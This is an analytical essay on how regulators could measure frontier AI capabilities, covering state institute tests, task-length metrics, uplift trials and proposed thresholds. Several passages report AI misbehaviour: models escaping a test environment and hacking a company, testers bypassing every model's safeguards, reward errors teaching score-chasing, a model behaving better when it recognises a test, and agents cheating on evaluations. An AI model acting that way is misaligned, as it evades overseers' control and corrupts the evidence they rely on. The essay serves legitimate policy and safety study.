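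The office has few people to use its powers. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, and Uuk cites a *New York Times* count from September of about 40 in its AI safety unit. The Act also generally exempts testing before a model's release. This made it unclear whether the Act covered an incident in July, when OpenAI models escaped from a restricted test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

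### How the UK institute tests models

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, summarises two years of tests on more than 30 systems. AISI chose language models that were among the most capable of their time and likely to be used where the stakes are high, and added some open-source models for comparison. A research body can leave such judgements vague, but a regulator would have to justify each choice to the company concerned.

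The easiest tests to run are sets of questions that software can grade. AISI wrote two private sets, one in biology and one in chemistry, each with more than 280 open-ended questions on topics such as experiment design and laboratory technique. People with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. In biology, the best models of 2025 scored about 60% higher than the experts in relative terms, which is a score of roughly 61% (0.38 × 1.6).

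Long-form tasks are closer to real work. A model writes the full instructions for a laboratory procedure, and other AI models grade them on a ten-point scale. A score below five means an essential component is missing. AISI had some of the procedures carried out in a laboratory to check that the scale was valid. Models first produced workable instructions in late 2024.

Agent tasks give the model tools and a goal. On AISI's software tasks that would take a person at least an hour, the best models succeeded less than 5% of the time in late 2023 and over 40% of the time by mid-2025. On apprentice-level cyber tasks, the success rate rose from under 9% to 50% over about the same period. In 2025, for the first time, a model completed an expert-level cyber task, which usually requires more than ten years' experience.

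These figures depend on how hard the testers try. AISI spent two weeks improving the instructions and tools around one model, which raised the model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks by nearly ten percentage points. The improved set-up also needed only about 13% as much text as the older one to reach a 25% success rate. AISI accepts that its results may generally understate what models can do.

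### Trials with novices

A model that outscores experts may still be of little use to an amateur who cannot tell good advice from bad. AISI therefore runs uplift studies, which compare people who have a model's help with people who do not. In one study, people without a scientific background wrote instructions for recovering a virus, using either a leading model or the internet alone. The odds of writing workable instructions were 4.7 times as high in the group with the model (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

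Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so the practical effect of a 4.7-fold increase in the odds depends on how well people do without the model. If 20% of them succeed with the internet alone, 54% would succeed with the model. If only 2% succeed with the internet alone, about 9% would succeed with the model. A law that limited uplift would have to specify which of these measures it meant, which novices to test and how much time to give them.

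Writing instructions is also easier than following them. AISI reports that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with access to a language model, and that those who used it more did better. The second finding is weaker evidence, because the keenest participants may have used the model more and also worked harder.

There is no settled way to run such trials. NIST published a first draft of guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, on 24 November 2026, and it is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

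### How the US centre compares models

CAISI has mostly published evaluations of Chinese models, and it usually reports the gap between them and American ones. Its first report on DeepSeek, in 2025, found that the company's models lagged behind US models in performance, cost and security, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI next tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released that November, on cyber tasks, software engineering, science and mathematics. It was the most capable Chinese model at its release but only modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1.

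In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five areas. It concluded that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Digital Today reports that the closest match was OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025.

Measuring a gap in months suits CAISI's task of tracking international competition, but the same number of months can represent different gaps in ability. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every seven months, a model eight months behind can handle tasks about 45% as long as the leader's. If it doubles every 3.6 months, the figure is about 21%. The gap also doesn't measure danger, because a model can fall further behind the leader while becoming more useful to a criminal.

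NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is the most detailed recent evaluation. AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, before the company released its parameters. One test, ExploitBench, covers 41 real flaws in the software Chrome uses to run web pages' code. A model earns credit for each stage of turning a flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, until then the most cyber-capable open model. But it never reached the most serious stage, running its own code on the target, which the best models reached on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

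The other test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which would take an expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 got to step 17, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the most capable American models to step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best models in earlier tests did so in six and seven out of ten.

Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. The exact 95% confidence interval is 0.3% to 45% for one success in ten, and 26% to 88% for six in ten. The average number of steps completed is more informative because even failed attacks contribute to it.

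One finding in the joint assessment is not relative to other models. Because Kimi K3 completed the attack once, the testers concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks unaided once someone gives it a way in. They also note that, unlike in a real attack, the simulated network had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. This kind of finding is more useful than a ranking for a law about danger, although its conditions are hard to reduce to a number.

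### Task length as a measure of ability

METR's time horizon, which Vanschoren proposed as evidence about loss of control, is the best-known attempt to express an AI agent's ability in everyday units. METR is a non-profit, not a state institute, but AISI uses its method too. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the steps. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. An AI agent then attempts every task six times, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

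chance of success = 1 / (1 + (task length / time horizon)^k),

where k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When the task length equals the time horizon, the chance is 50%. With a horizon of two hours and k = 1, the agent would complete 80% of half-hour tasks but only 20% of eight-hour ones.

The time horizon measures how long a task takes a person, and the AI agent is usually several times faster. The people are also new to the project, so a task that takes them two hours may take an experienced employee much less. The 50% chance of success is an average over tasks of that length, not the chance on each one. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always completed about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest.

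The estimates become very uncertain for the strongest models. In January 2026, METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Opus 4.5's successor, Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. A legal limit of eight hours would fall inside both intervals, so the test could not show whether either model exceeded it.

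The cause is a shortage of long tasks. Of the 228 tasks in the set METR introduced that month, 31 take eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those and estimated the lengths of the rest. By May, METR was warning that its figures above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR has since added much longer tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing coverage in *The Information*, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year, so if a test's longest tasks took a person a month, models would soon be able to complete them.

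For the update, METR also tested models on work that needs judgement. It had them design new AI evaluations, none of which its staff found useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The headline figure of a working week therefore applies mainly to tasks whose results a computer can check.

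Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks with results from 26 AIs and dropped the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the AIs. Progressing from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. This is a problem for anyone who extrapolates the trend in time horizons, but less so for a legal cut-off of several hours, because difficulty rises fairly steadily in that range.

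Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's time horizons with data on how AI is used inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, estimates on METR's scale were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Those estimates were converted from the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the conversion may explain part of the gap. But METR also expects time horizons to differ greatly between kinds of work, and has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. A regulator using the measure would have to specify which kind of work it applied to.

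AISI's version for cyber tasks uses experts' estimates of how long each task takes rather than measured times. By this measure, the length of tasks that models can complete rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025, doubling at least every eight months.

### Would two laboratories agree?

If a score is to have legal effect, a second competent laboratory should be able to reproduce it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science is the obvious place to check this. It has ten members, including the UK, the US, Japan and the EU, according to NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations*. Its members have run joint exercises since they first met in November 2024. In the first, American, British and Singaporean testers all examined Llama 3.1 405B, and a later one in 2025 covered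 AI agents. The exercises were mainly a way to compare and improve methods, rather than to establish how far two official scores for the same model might diverge.

The Kimi K3 assessment doesn't settle this either, because AISI and CAISI published one shared set of results. Testers' scores for GPT-4o on GPQA-diamond differed by about ten points, which gives a rough idea of the problem, although different versions of the model may explain part of the gap. GPQA-diamond is a multiple-choice test, and agent tests leave far more to the tester's discretion.

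The network has agreed on some common practices, but only for the simpler tests. Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (July 2026) excludes agent tests, which raise further questions about the software around the model and the environment it works in. It also excludes attempts to break a model's safeguards and the interpretation of results. A legal test would need rules for interpretation most of all, because someone has to decide what a given score means for a company.

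NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft, AI 800-2, that was open for comment until 31 March 2026. The draft's first two practices are to define the evaluation's purpose and to choose benchmarks that fit it. Researchers at Princeton replied that testers should measure how reliably a model performs as well as how accurately. The guidance is voluntary. CAISI's own observation that many evaluations "do not precisely articulate what has been measured" shows why it is needed.

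A companion document, AI 800-3, covers the statistics. According to ExecutiveGov, it distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on all questions of that kind. The first is enough to rank models, but lawmakers need the second, because a company's duties should not depend on the particular 198 science questions in a benchmark. NIST recommends a statistical model that estimates the effects of the questions and of the AI models together, and tried it on 22 leading models and three benchmarks, including GPQA-diamond.

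Two other NIST projects take opposite approaches to testing. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a programme, announced in July 2026, that will grade models on data only NIST holds, which would make it hard for developers to train on the questions. A draft framework from August instead helps organisations design their own evaluations and avoid "one-size-fits-all tests", according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). Designing its own evaluation is sensible for a hospital choosing software, but a law needs the same test for all competing companies because it has to treat them alike.

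### What a regulator could adopt

The comparison in the Kimi K3 assessment would transfer best to regulation. It tests every model on the same simulated network, with the same limit on how much text it can process, and measures how far each is from the leading models. This fits the AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, which is also relative to the most advanced models. However, a regulator would need more attempts. With 100 instead of ten, at ten times the cost, the confidence interval would be about 5% to 18% for a 10% success rate and about 50% to 70% for a 60% rate, so the two would no longer overlap.

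The regulator would also have to decide whether to test models with their safeguards on. AISI and CAISI measured the full ability of the American models by switching off some of their safeguards, which required the developers' help. The AI Office could try to require such access. Testing without safeguards makes sense for classification, because AISI has found a way around the safeguards of every system it has tested, and the answers it then gets are nearly as accurate as an unprotected model's. But the effort required varies widely, and rose from ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. General ability does little to predict how well a model resists attack, since GPQA scores explained only about 10% of the differences between models. A regulator could therefore reasonably use capability to decide which models should be subject to duties, and a separate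 test of safeguards to decide whether a company has met them.

Comparing a model's score with human experts' scores lets judges and companies understand what it means. But it is too late to use expert performance as the cut-off for the upper tier, because every leading model that AISI tests already beats the institute's experts at solving laboratory problems. Expert performance would work better as a minimum level for concern that stays the same when newer models appear.

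Trials with novices come closest to measuring the harm that legislators have in mind, but they take too long to run on every new model, and the result for one group of volunteers may not hold for another. A regulator could use an occasional trial to check whether quicker tests predict how much a model helps novices in practice. Task length is a poor cut-off near the frontier as long as its error ranges span a factor of ten or more, though it could still identify models that are clearly below the limit.

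A regulator would find it harder to adopt AISI's secrecy. AISI doesn't disclose the details of its most dangerous tasks, and until its 2025 report it had mainly shared its results with government and AI companies. This is prudent for research on weapons, but a company facing a fine will want to see the evidence against it. A court could let independent experts inspect the tasks in confidence, though this would slow the decision.

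The institutes can also choose what to test, and METR says it skips some releases because it lacks capacity. An enforcement agency can't treat companies so unevenly. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, including time for people to check whether the agent cheated. In Kumar and Manning's median forecast, 32 new models pass 10^25 FLOP in 2026. Testing them one after another would take 32 to 64 weeks for this measure alone, before any work on biology or on drawing out a model's best performance. The AI Office could run some evaluations in parallel or hire outside testers, but with about 40 people it would still have to limit the full set of tests to a few models and choose them by a less demanding method.

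## Setting a capability threshold before the test exists

A law can describe a dangerous ability long before anyone can measure it. The 2023 US executive order on AI described models that would help a non-expert make a biological weapon. Most readers would understand roughly what that meant, but two competent testers could disagree about whether a particular model had that ability. The legal question is whether such a description can bind a company while testers disagree, and who should get the benefit of the doubt.

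### Rules and standards

A speed limit of 90 kilometres an hour is a rule, and a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard. In *Rules versus Standards*, the legal economist Louis Kaplow (1992) distinguishes the two by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while a court or agency decides what a standard requires afterwards, when it applies the standard to what somebody did.

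Rules and standards also require work at different stages. Officials writing a rule have to study the subject and settle on a figure. A standard takes less work to write, but everyone it covers has to guess how a court will read it, and the court has to decide case by case. Kaplow therefore favours rules for conduct that happens often and in much the same way, such as driving, and standards for conduct that is rare or varied.

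By that reasoning, standards suit advanced AI. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that only 32 new models will pass 10^25 FLOP in 2026, and these models differ in design and use. A standard also lets the decision-maker use knowledge that did not exist when the legislature voted, which is valuable when a benchmark can become obsolete within a year.

A legal standard only postpones the measurement. A judge deciding whether a driver was going too fast can hear witnesses and look at skid marks, but one deciding whether a model gives "significant" help to a weapon-maker may get two expert reports that draw opposite conclusions from the same experiment. Courts usually apply standards after the event, but a developer can't recall a model's parameters after releasing them. Somebody therefore has to apply a capability standard before release, when a vague answer harms the company most.

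The AI Act combines a standard, its definition of high-impact capabilities, with a rule, a training compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Under Article 51, a model trained with more compute than that is presumed to have high-impact capabilities.

### From tolerable risk to a level of ability

*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) starts with the harm itself. A risk threshold specifies how much risk is too much. For example, it might require that a model not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a certain amount of damage by more than a certain number of percentage points. A capability threshold describes an ability that would make the risk too great, and a compute threshold is an even less direct proxy for risk. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably.

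Suppose, for example, that a regulator will not let a model raise the yearly chance of a successful biological attack by more than 0.1 percentage points. If fifty people a year attempt an attack, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success without help, the yearly chance is about 0.05%. A model that makes each attempt five times as likely to succeed raises this to 0.25%, an increase of 0.2 percentage points, which is over the limit. If only ten people a year make the attempt, the same model raises the chance from 0.01% to 0.05%, an increase of 0.04 percentage points, which the regulator would accept. A trial with volunteers might help estimate how much the model improves each attempt's chance of success, but no test of the model can measure how many people will attempt an attack.

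Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then base their decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. The regulator's limit lets a model make success at most three times as likely if there are 50 attackers, or 11 times as likely if there are ten. Koessler and colleagues add that regulators are ultimately the most legitimate bodies to set risk thresholds, which makes sense because a company that sets its own decides how much danger other people should accept.

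Risk thresholds are common in other safety-critical industries, as Koessler and colleagues also point out. Under American aviation guidance, a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system is acceptable only if engineers expect it less than about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can support such an estimate with failure records for individual parts and decades of flying. Nobody has comparable records of attacks carried out with AI, so if an AI law set a risk threshold for now, a company and a regulator could argue indefinitely about the estimates.

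Legislators and companies have tried or proposed four ways to make a capability threshold work without a settled test.

| Approach | Who decides | Evidence | Burden of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute filter, then evaluation | Legislature or regulator sets the filter; the law has to say who judges the results | Count of operations, then test results | Developer above the figure has to test; regulator has to justify covering a model below it |
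| Worded threshold, with tiers written by the developer | Developer, under a regulator's supervision | Tests the developer chooses | Developer has to justify its tiers; regulator has to show that they are inadequate |
| Safeguards unless the developer can rule the ability out | Developer, or a regulator if a law adopts the approach | The same tests, including inconclusive ones | Developer has to show that the ability is absent |
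| Shared limit on perplexity | Developers, by agreement | Prediction error on an agreed text | Developer has to show adequate safeguards before passing the limit |

### Compute as a filter, evaluation as the test

Pistillo and colleagues would treat a compute threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny", with a mechanism for updating it. Such a threshold can bind a developer immediately, because the first duty is to run tests and report the results, which a company can do before anyone agrees on a pass mark.

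Capability tests change nothing unless someone decides which results are too dangerous. California requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risk but lets them choose the thresholds, so a company can meet its duty to test and disclose without any official having made that decision.

Pistillo and colleagues see another use for compute that needs no statutory figure. In a negligence case, a court could treat the scale of a training run as one indication that the developer should have foreseen harm. In applying the negligence standard, the court could weigh compute against other facts, such as the developer's test results. This is more flexible than a fixed threshold, but a court can do it only after somebody has been hurt and sues.

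The filter also fails if dangerous models fall below it. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a developer may in future be able to stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26 FLOP, even with no limit on the pace of its research. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account of Kaplan's post by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports this view and adds that Anthropic has called since June 2026 for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers. A company seldom asks for a rule that would cover more of its own models, so the request is fairly strong evidence that the higher threshold has stopped working. But a lower threshold would work only until training methods improve again.

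### The Code of Practice and its tiers

The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Outside experts drafted it with comments from companies and civil society. Signing is voluntary. Signatories can rely on the Code to show that they meet the AI Act's duties, while other providers must show compliance another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

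That chapter requires providers of models with systemic risk to set tiers that are "measurable" and "defined in terms of model capabilities". The requirement covers four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, at least one tier must be higher than the model has reached, and the provider must include a safety margin when judging whether the risk is acceptable. In Kaplow's terms, the Code is a standard that requires each company to write its own rule.

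Most of the tiers that companies wrote are still descriptions rather than test scores. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 rates a model "High" in biology if it gives novices meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered. Fixing the year is sensible because if each new model were compared with the tools that existed at the time, it would add only a little to the last, and none might ever qualify. An internal group weighs the test results and advises the company's leadership, but no particular score puts a model in the tier.

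Google DeepMind also describes its critical levels in words, but it adds alert thresholds, which are test results that indicate a model may be approaching a critical level. These are closer to the Code's requirements because an outsider could in principle rerun the test and check whether the model reached the threshold.

A technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading developers, suggests measuring such a tier with an uplift trial, in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack. The trial measures the increase in their success, but the Code leaves the company to decide how large an increase is intolerable and to defend that judgement.

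xAI went furthest towards hard numbers. Its risk management framework of August 2025, published weeks after it signed the chapter, accepted a model for deployment if it answered fewer than one in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with weapons. For loss of control, the model had to lie in fewer than half the cases on MASK, a benchmark that checks whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. Anybody can check such figures. But they measure how a model tends to behave, and a model that refuses 96% of requests may still know how to make a pathogen. The Code allows tendencies only as an addition to capabilities, so these criteria alone seem to fall short of its wording. Demanding measurability before good measures exist can push a company towards whatever it can count.

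The Code also affects who makes the decision inside a company, because Commitment 8 requires providers to assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from October, offers a checklist for assigning these responsibilities because it finds that this part of the commitment most needs clarification. Clear responsibilities make it harder for a company to claim that nobody noticed a model approaching a tier, but they don't show where the tier should be.

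The approach works only if the AI Office is willing to reject unsuitable tiers. Two developers with equally capable models can now reach different conclusions because they set different thresholds, and either can revise its framework as a model approaches a threshold. To object, the office has to show that a tier is unsuitable, but it has no agreed test of its own to compare with the company's.

### When a developer cannot rule the ability out

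Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety framework, required Anthropic to act as though a model had reached a capability threshold unless it could show that the model was below it. The weapons threshold covered models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which included filters against dangerous questions about weapons and stronger defences against theft of the model's parameters. Anthropic had ruled out that any earlier model had passed the threshold for these protections. It could no longer do so for Claude Opus 4, although it had not determined that the model had passed it. In one trial of planning how to acquire a biological weapon, people with the model's help scored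 about two and a half times as high as people with only the internet.

OpenAI made a similar decision on 17 July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and use other tools. It treated the system as High capability in biology and chemistry and turned on the matching safeguards, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

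Both companies thus acted on a threshold defined in words, without a decisive test. The reversed burden of proof also gives developers who want to avoid expensive safeguards a reason to build better tests. But if a careless test counts as ruling the ability out, the easiest way to avoid those safeguards is to test carelessly.

A law that borrowed the approach would therefore have to define what "ruling out" means. Suppose that a model fails a task in all ten attempts. At 95% confidence, its true success rate could still be as high as

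1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26%.

Testers would need about 300 failures in a row to rule out a success rate above 1%. That result would apply only to the prompts and tools they used, which may be worse than an attacker's.

The trigger may also stop distinguishing between models. Once the best models outscore experts on the available tests, no frontier developer can rule out that its model could help a novice, so all of them must apply the safeguards. That may well be the right outcome for public safety, but a regulator could have reached it by covering every leading model from the start.

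Both companies have since changed their practice. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, dropped the company's promise to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind, and put more weight on regular public risk reports. Anthropic said its thresholds had proved more ambiguous than expected, because models had come close to them without clearly passing them. The same month, OpenAI extended its precautionary approach to cybersecurity by treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High in that field, again without definitive evidence.

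Anthropic's revision shows that a company can rewrite its promise when keeping it becomes difficult, which is the main weakness of leaving this to company policy. Under a statute, the burden would stay where the legislature put it, and a regulator could reject a developer's claim to have ruled the ability out, much as the Commission can reject a rebuttal under Article 52.

### A limit on perplexity

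The newest proposal uses one quantity, perplexity, to represent all of a model's abilities instead of naming particular ones. Perplexity is the mathematical constant e raised to the power of a model's loss. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing between two equally likely ones. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that GPT-3.5 scores about 0.99 on OpenAI's chart and the latest models score below 0.8. These must be loss figures, since perplexity can't be lower than 1, and they correspond to perplexities of about 2.7 for GPT-3.5 and below about 2.2 for the latest models.

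Pachocki wants developers to adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and to promise not to pass them until they understand their models better and have better monitoring tools. They would also agree on ways to test models and check one another's safety claims. 机器之心 summarises the reasons for choosing perplexity: it condenses broad ability into one number, saturates less easily than a benchmark, may give warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test, and can be measured before reinforcement learning begins.

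Eight days later, on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. These limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and companies would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the essay does not specify where that limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement.

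Downes (2026), in the short commentary *People must remain in control of the future*, considers the essay's proposal a fancy way of proposing no limits at all. This criticism is fair to the proposal as it stands, because without an outside judge each company would decide whether its own proof was good enough. But the principle is sound, since requiring proof before a company may pass a threshold can be a real limit. The perplexity figure would be a rule, but "sufficient safeguards" is a standard, and the hardest part of the measurement problem is now deciding whether a company has met it.

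The scale also doesn't show where to put the first limit. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's chart. Abilities can appear abruptly while prediction error falls smoothly. Pistillo and colleagues cite GPT-3's development, in which models could hardly do arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, and then improved quickly. Some researchers think such jumps come from scoring answers as either right or wrong, but that is the correct way to score many dangers, because an attack either works or it doesn't.

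Kaplan replied on 4 December with three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. One is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. 机器之心 reports that on OpenAI's curve, GPT-4.5 has a loss of 0.876 and o3 has a loss of 0.902. A limit of 0.89 would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model.

Developers could also easily make the loss score look worse. They could change how the learning rate falls at the end of pre-training, add other training objectives, or let the format of the test text differ from that of the training data. These changes need not weaken the finished model, and customers don't pay for a good loss score. Kaplan argues that a general capability index is harder to manipulate, because a company would have to sell a worse product or lie. But a company can sell a strong product and still give it poor tools for an official test.

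Kaplan also worries that a cap on pre-training would push companies to train smaller base models harder with reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a mistake in the reward for one of them can teach a model to chase scores instead of doing what people want. As evidence, Kaplan compares four recent models in an automated audit of misaligned behaviour, where lower scores are better.

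| Model, from smallest to largest base | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

The trend fits the argument, but four models from one company are thin evidence, and Kaplan calls it preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, so it may have scored well partly because it behaved better during the test. However, OpenAI found that models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan replies that the monitoring models improve too, and concludes that restricting only pre-training would be worse.

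Mowshowitz had complained a few days earlier that Anthropic preferred capability tests but had not named a concrete alternative. Kaplan's post proposes one but sets no thresholds. He would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index measured after all training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research and how involved people remain. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already reports some figures of this kind, including how much of Anthropic's research AI performs and how the company divides its compute.

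Kaplan also supports a cooling-off period, in which a company waits some days after training a new internal model before using it for AI research. This requires no capability threshold, because the end of a training run triggers the duty to wait. Companies could dispute when a run has ended, but that is easier to establish than how capable the model is.

To check the rest, Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access close to that of its own staff. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were unsure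 how to combine it. A regulator with the legal power to see all the same evidence could still find it hard to interpret.

Competitors may also need a government's permission to make an agreement. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has asked the US government for an antitrust waiver so that companies can coordinate on safety.

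### Legislating now or waiting for a test

The first argument for waiting is legal certainty. In EU law, a provision that carries penalties has to be clear enough for a company to foresee what it must do, with expert advice if necessary. A developer told to avoid "significant" help to novices can't calculate in advance whether a model complies, and could be fined 3% of global turnover for guessing wrong.

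Vague thresholds also let officials treat similar companies differently. An office with about 40 staff has to choose which models to examine, and if the threshold is a matter of judgement, a company under investigation can't easily show that a rival with the same results wasn't investigated. Such unequal treatment could occur without bad faith if two teams weighed the same trial differently.

Early laws can also keep a measure in use after it has stopped working. Epoch AI notes that when legislators drafted the AI Act, pre-training made up 90–99% of total training compute and was a reasonable proxy for capability. That proxy has since become less reliable, but the Act's compute threshold hasn't changed. Companies build their compliance around an existing threshold, and other legislatures copy it.

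But the case for waiting depends on a settled test arriving, and there is little sign of one. Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 that the abilities most relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. A legislature that waits for experts to agree might see several generations of models released and find the tests further behind than when it started. Some possible harms, such as the release of a dangerous model's parameters, are also irreversible.

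Law can also speed up measurement. The Commission recruited the JRC's experts because the Act already used terms that nobody could measure, and companies that signed the Code had to put their thresholds in writing. This effect is limited, since the JRC studies proposed methods but left others to set the cut-offs. But developers hold most of the evidence, and without a legal duty they decide how much of it to disclose. Since August 2025, Article 55 has required providers of models with systemic risk to test them adversarially. As Constantin observes, this covers much of what Amodei called for a year later as a voluntary step.

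The argument for acting early is therefore much stronger for some duties than for others. A threshold defined in words is a good enough basis for requiring a company to test a model, explain its reasoning and keep safeguards on while the evidence is unclear, because an error costs money and can be corrected. It is a poor basis for a large fine or a permanent ban, unless the company has ignored a specific instruction about a specific model.

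Lawmakers can also deliberately cover too much when the duty is light. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) face a similar problem in deciding which uses of compute a slowdown should restrict. They want a definition that companies can't easily evade and that reasonable experts would apply in the same way, and they would rather restrict some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI. The simplest definition that meets their conditions counts everything an AI company does, but they reject it because it would also restrict safety research. Over-inclusion is therefore more harmful when a rule restricts work than when it only requires paperwork.

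Lawmakers can reduce the risk of keeping a bad measure in law by defining the capability in the statute and specifying the test in secondary rules that a regulator can replace. The AI Act roughly follows this approach, though the Commission has apparently not yet used its power to amend the thresholds or add benchmarks.
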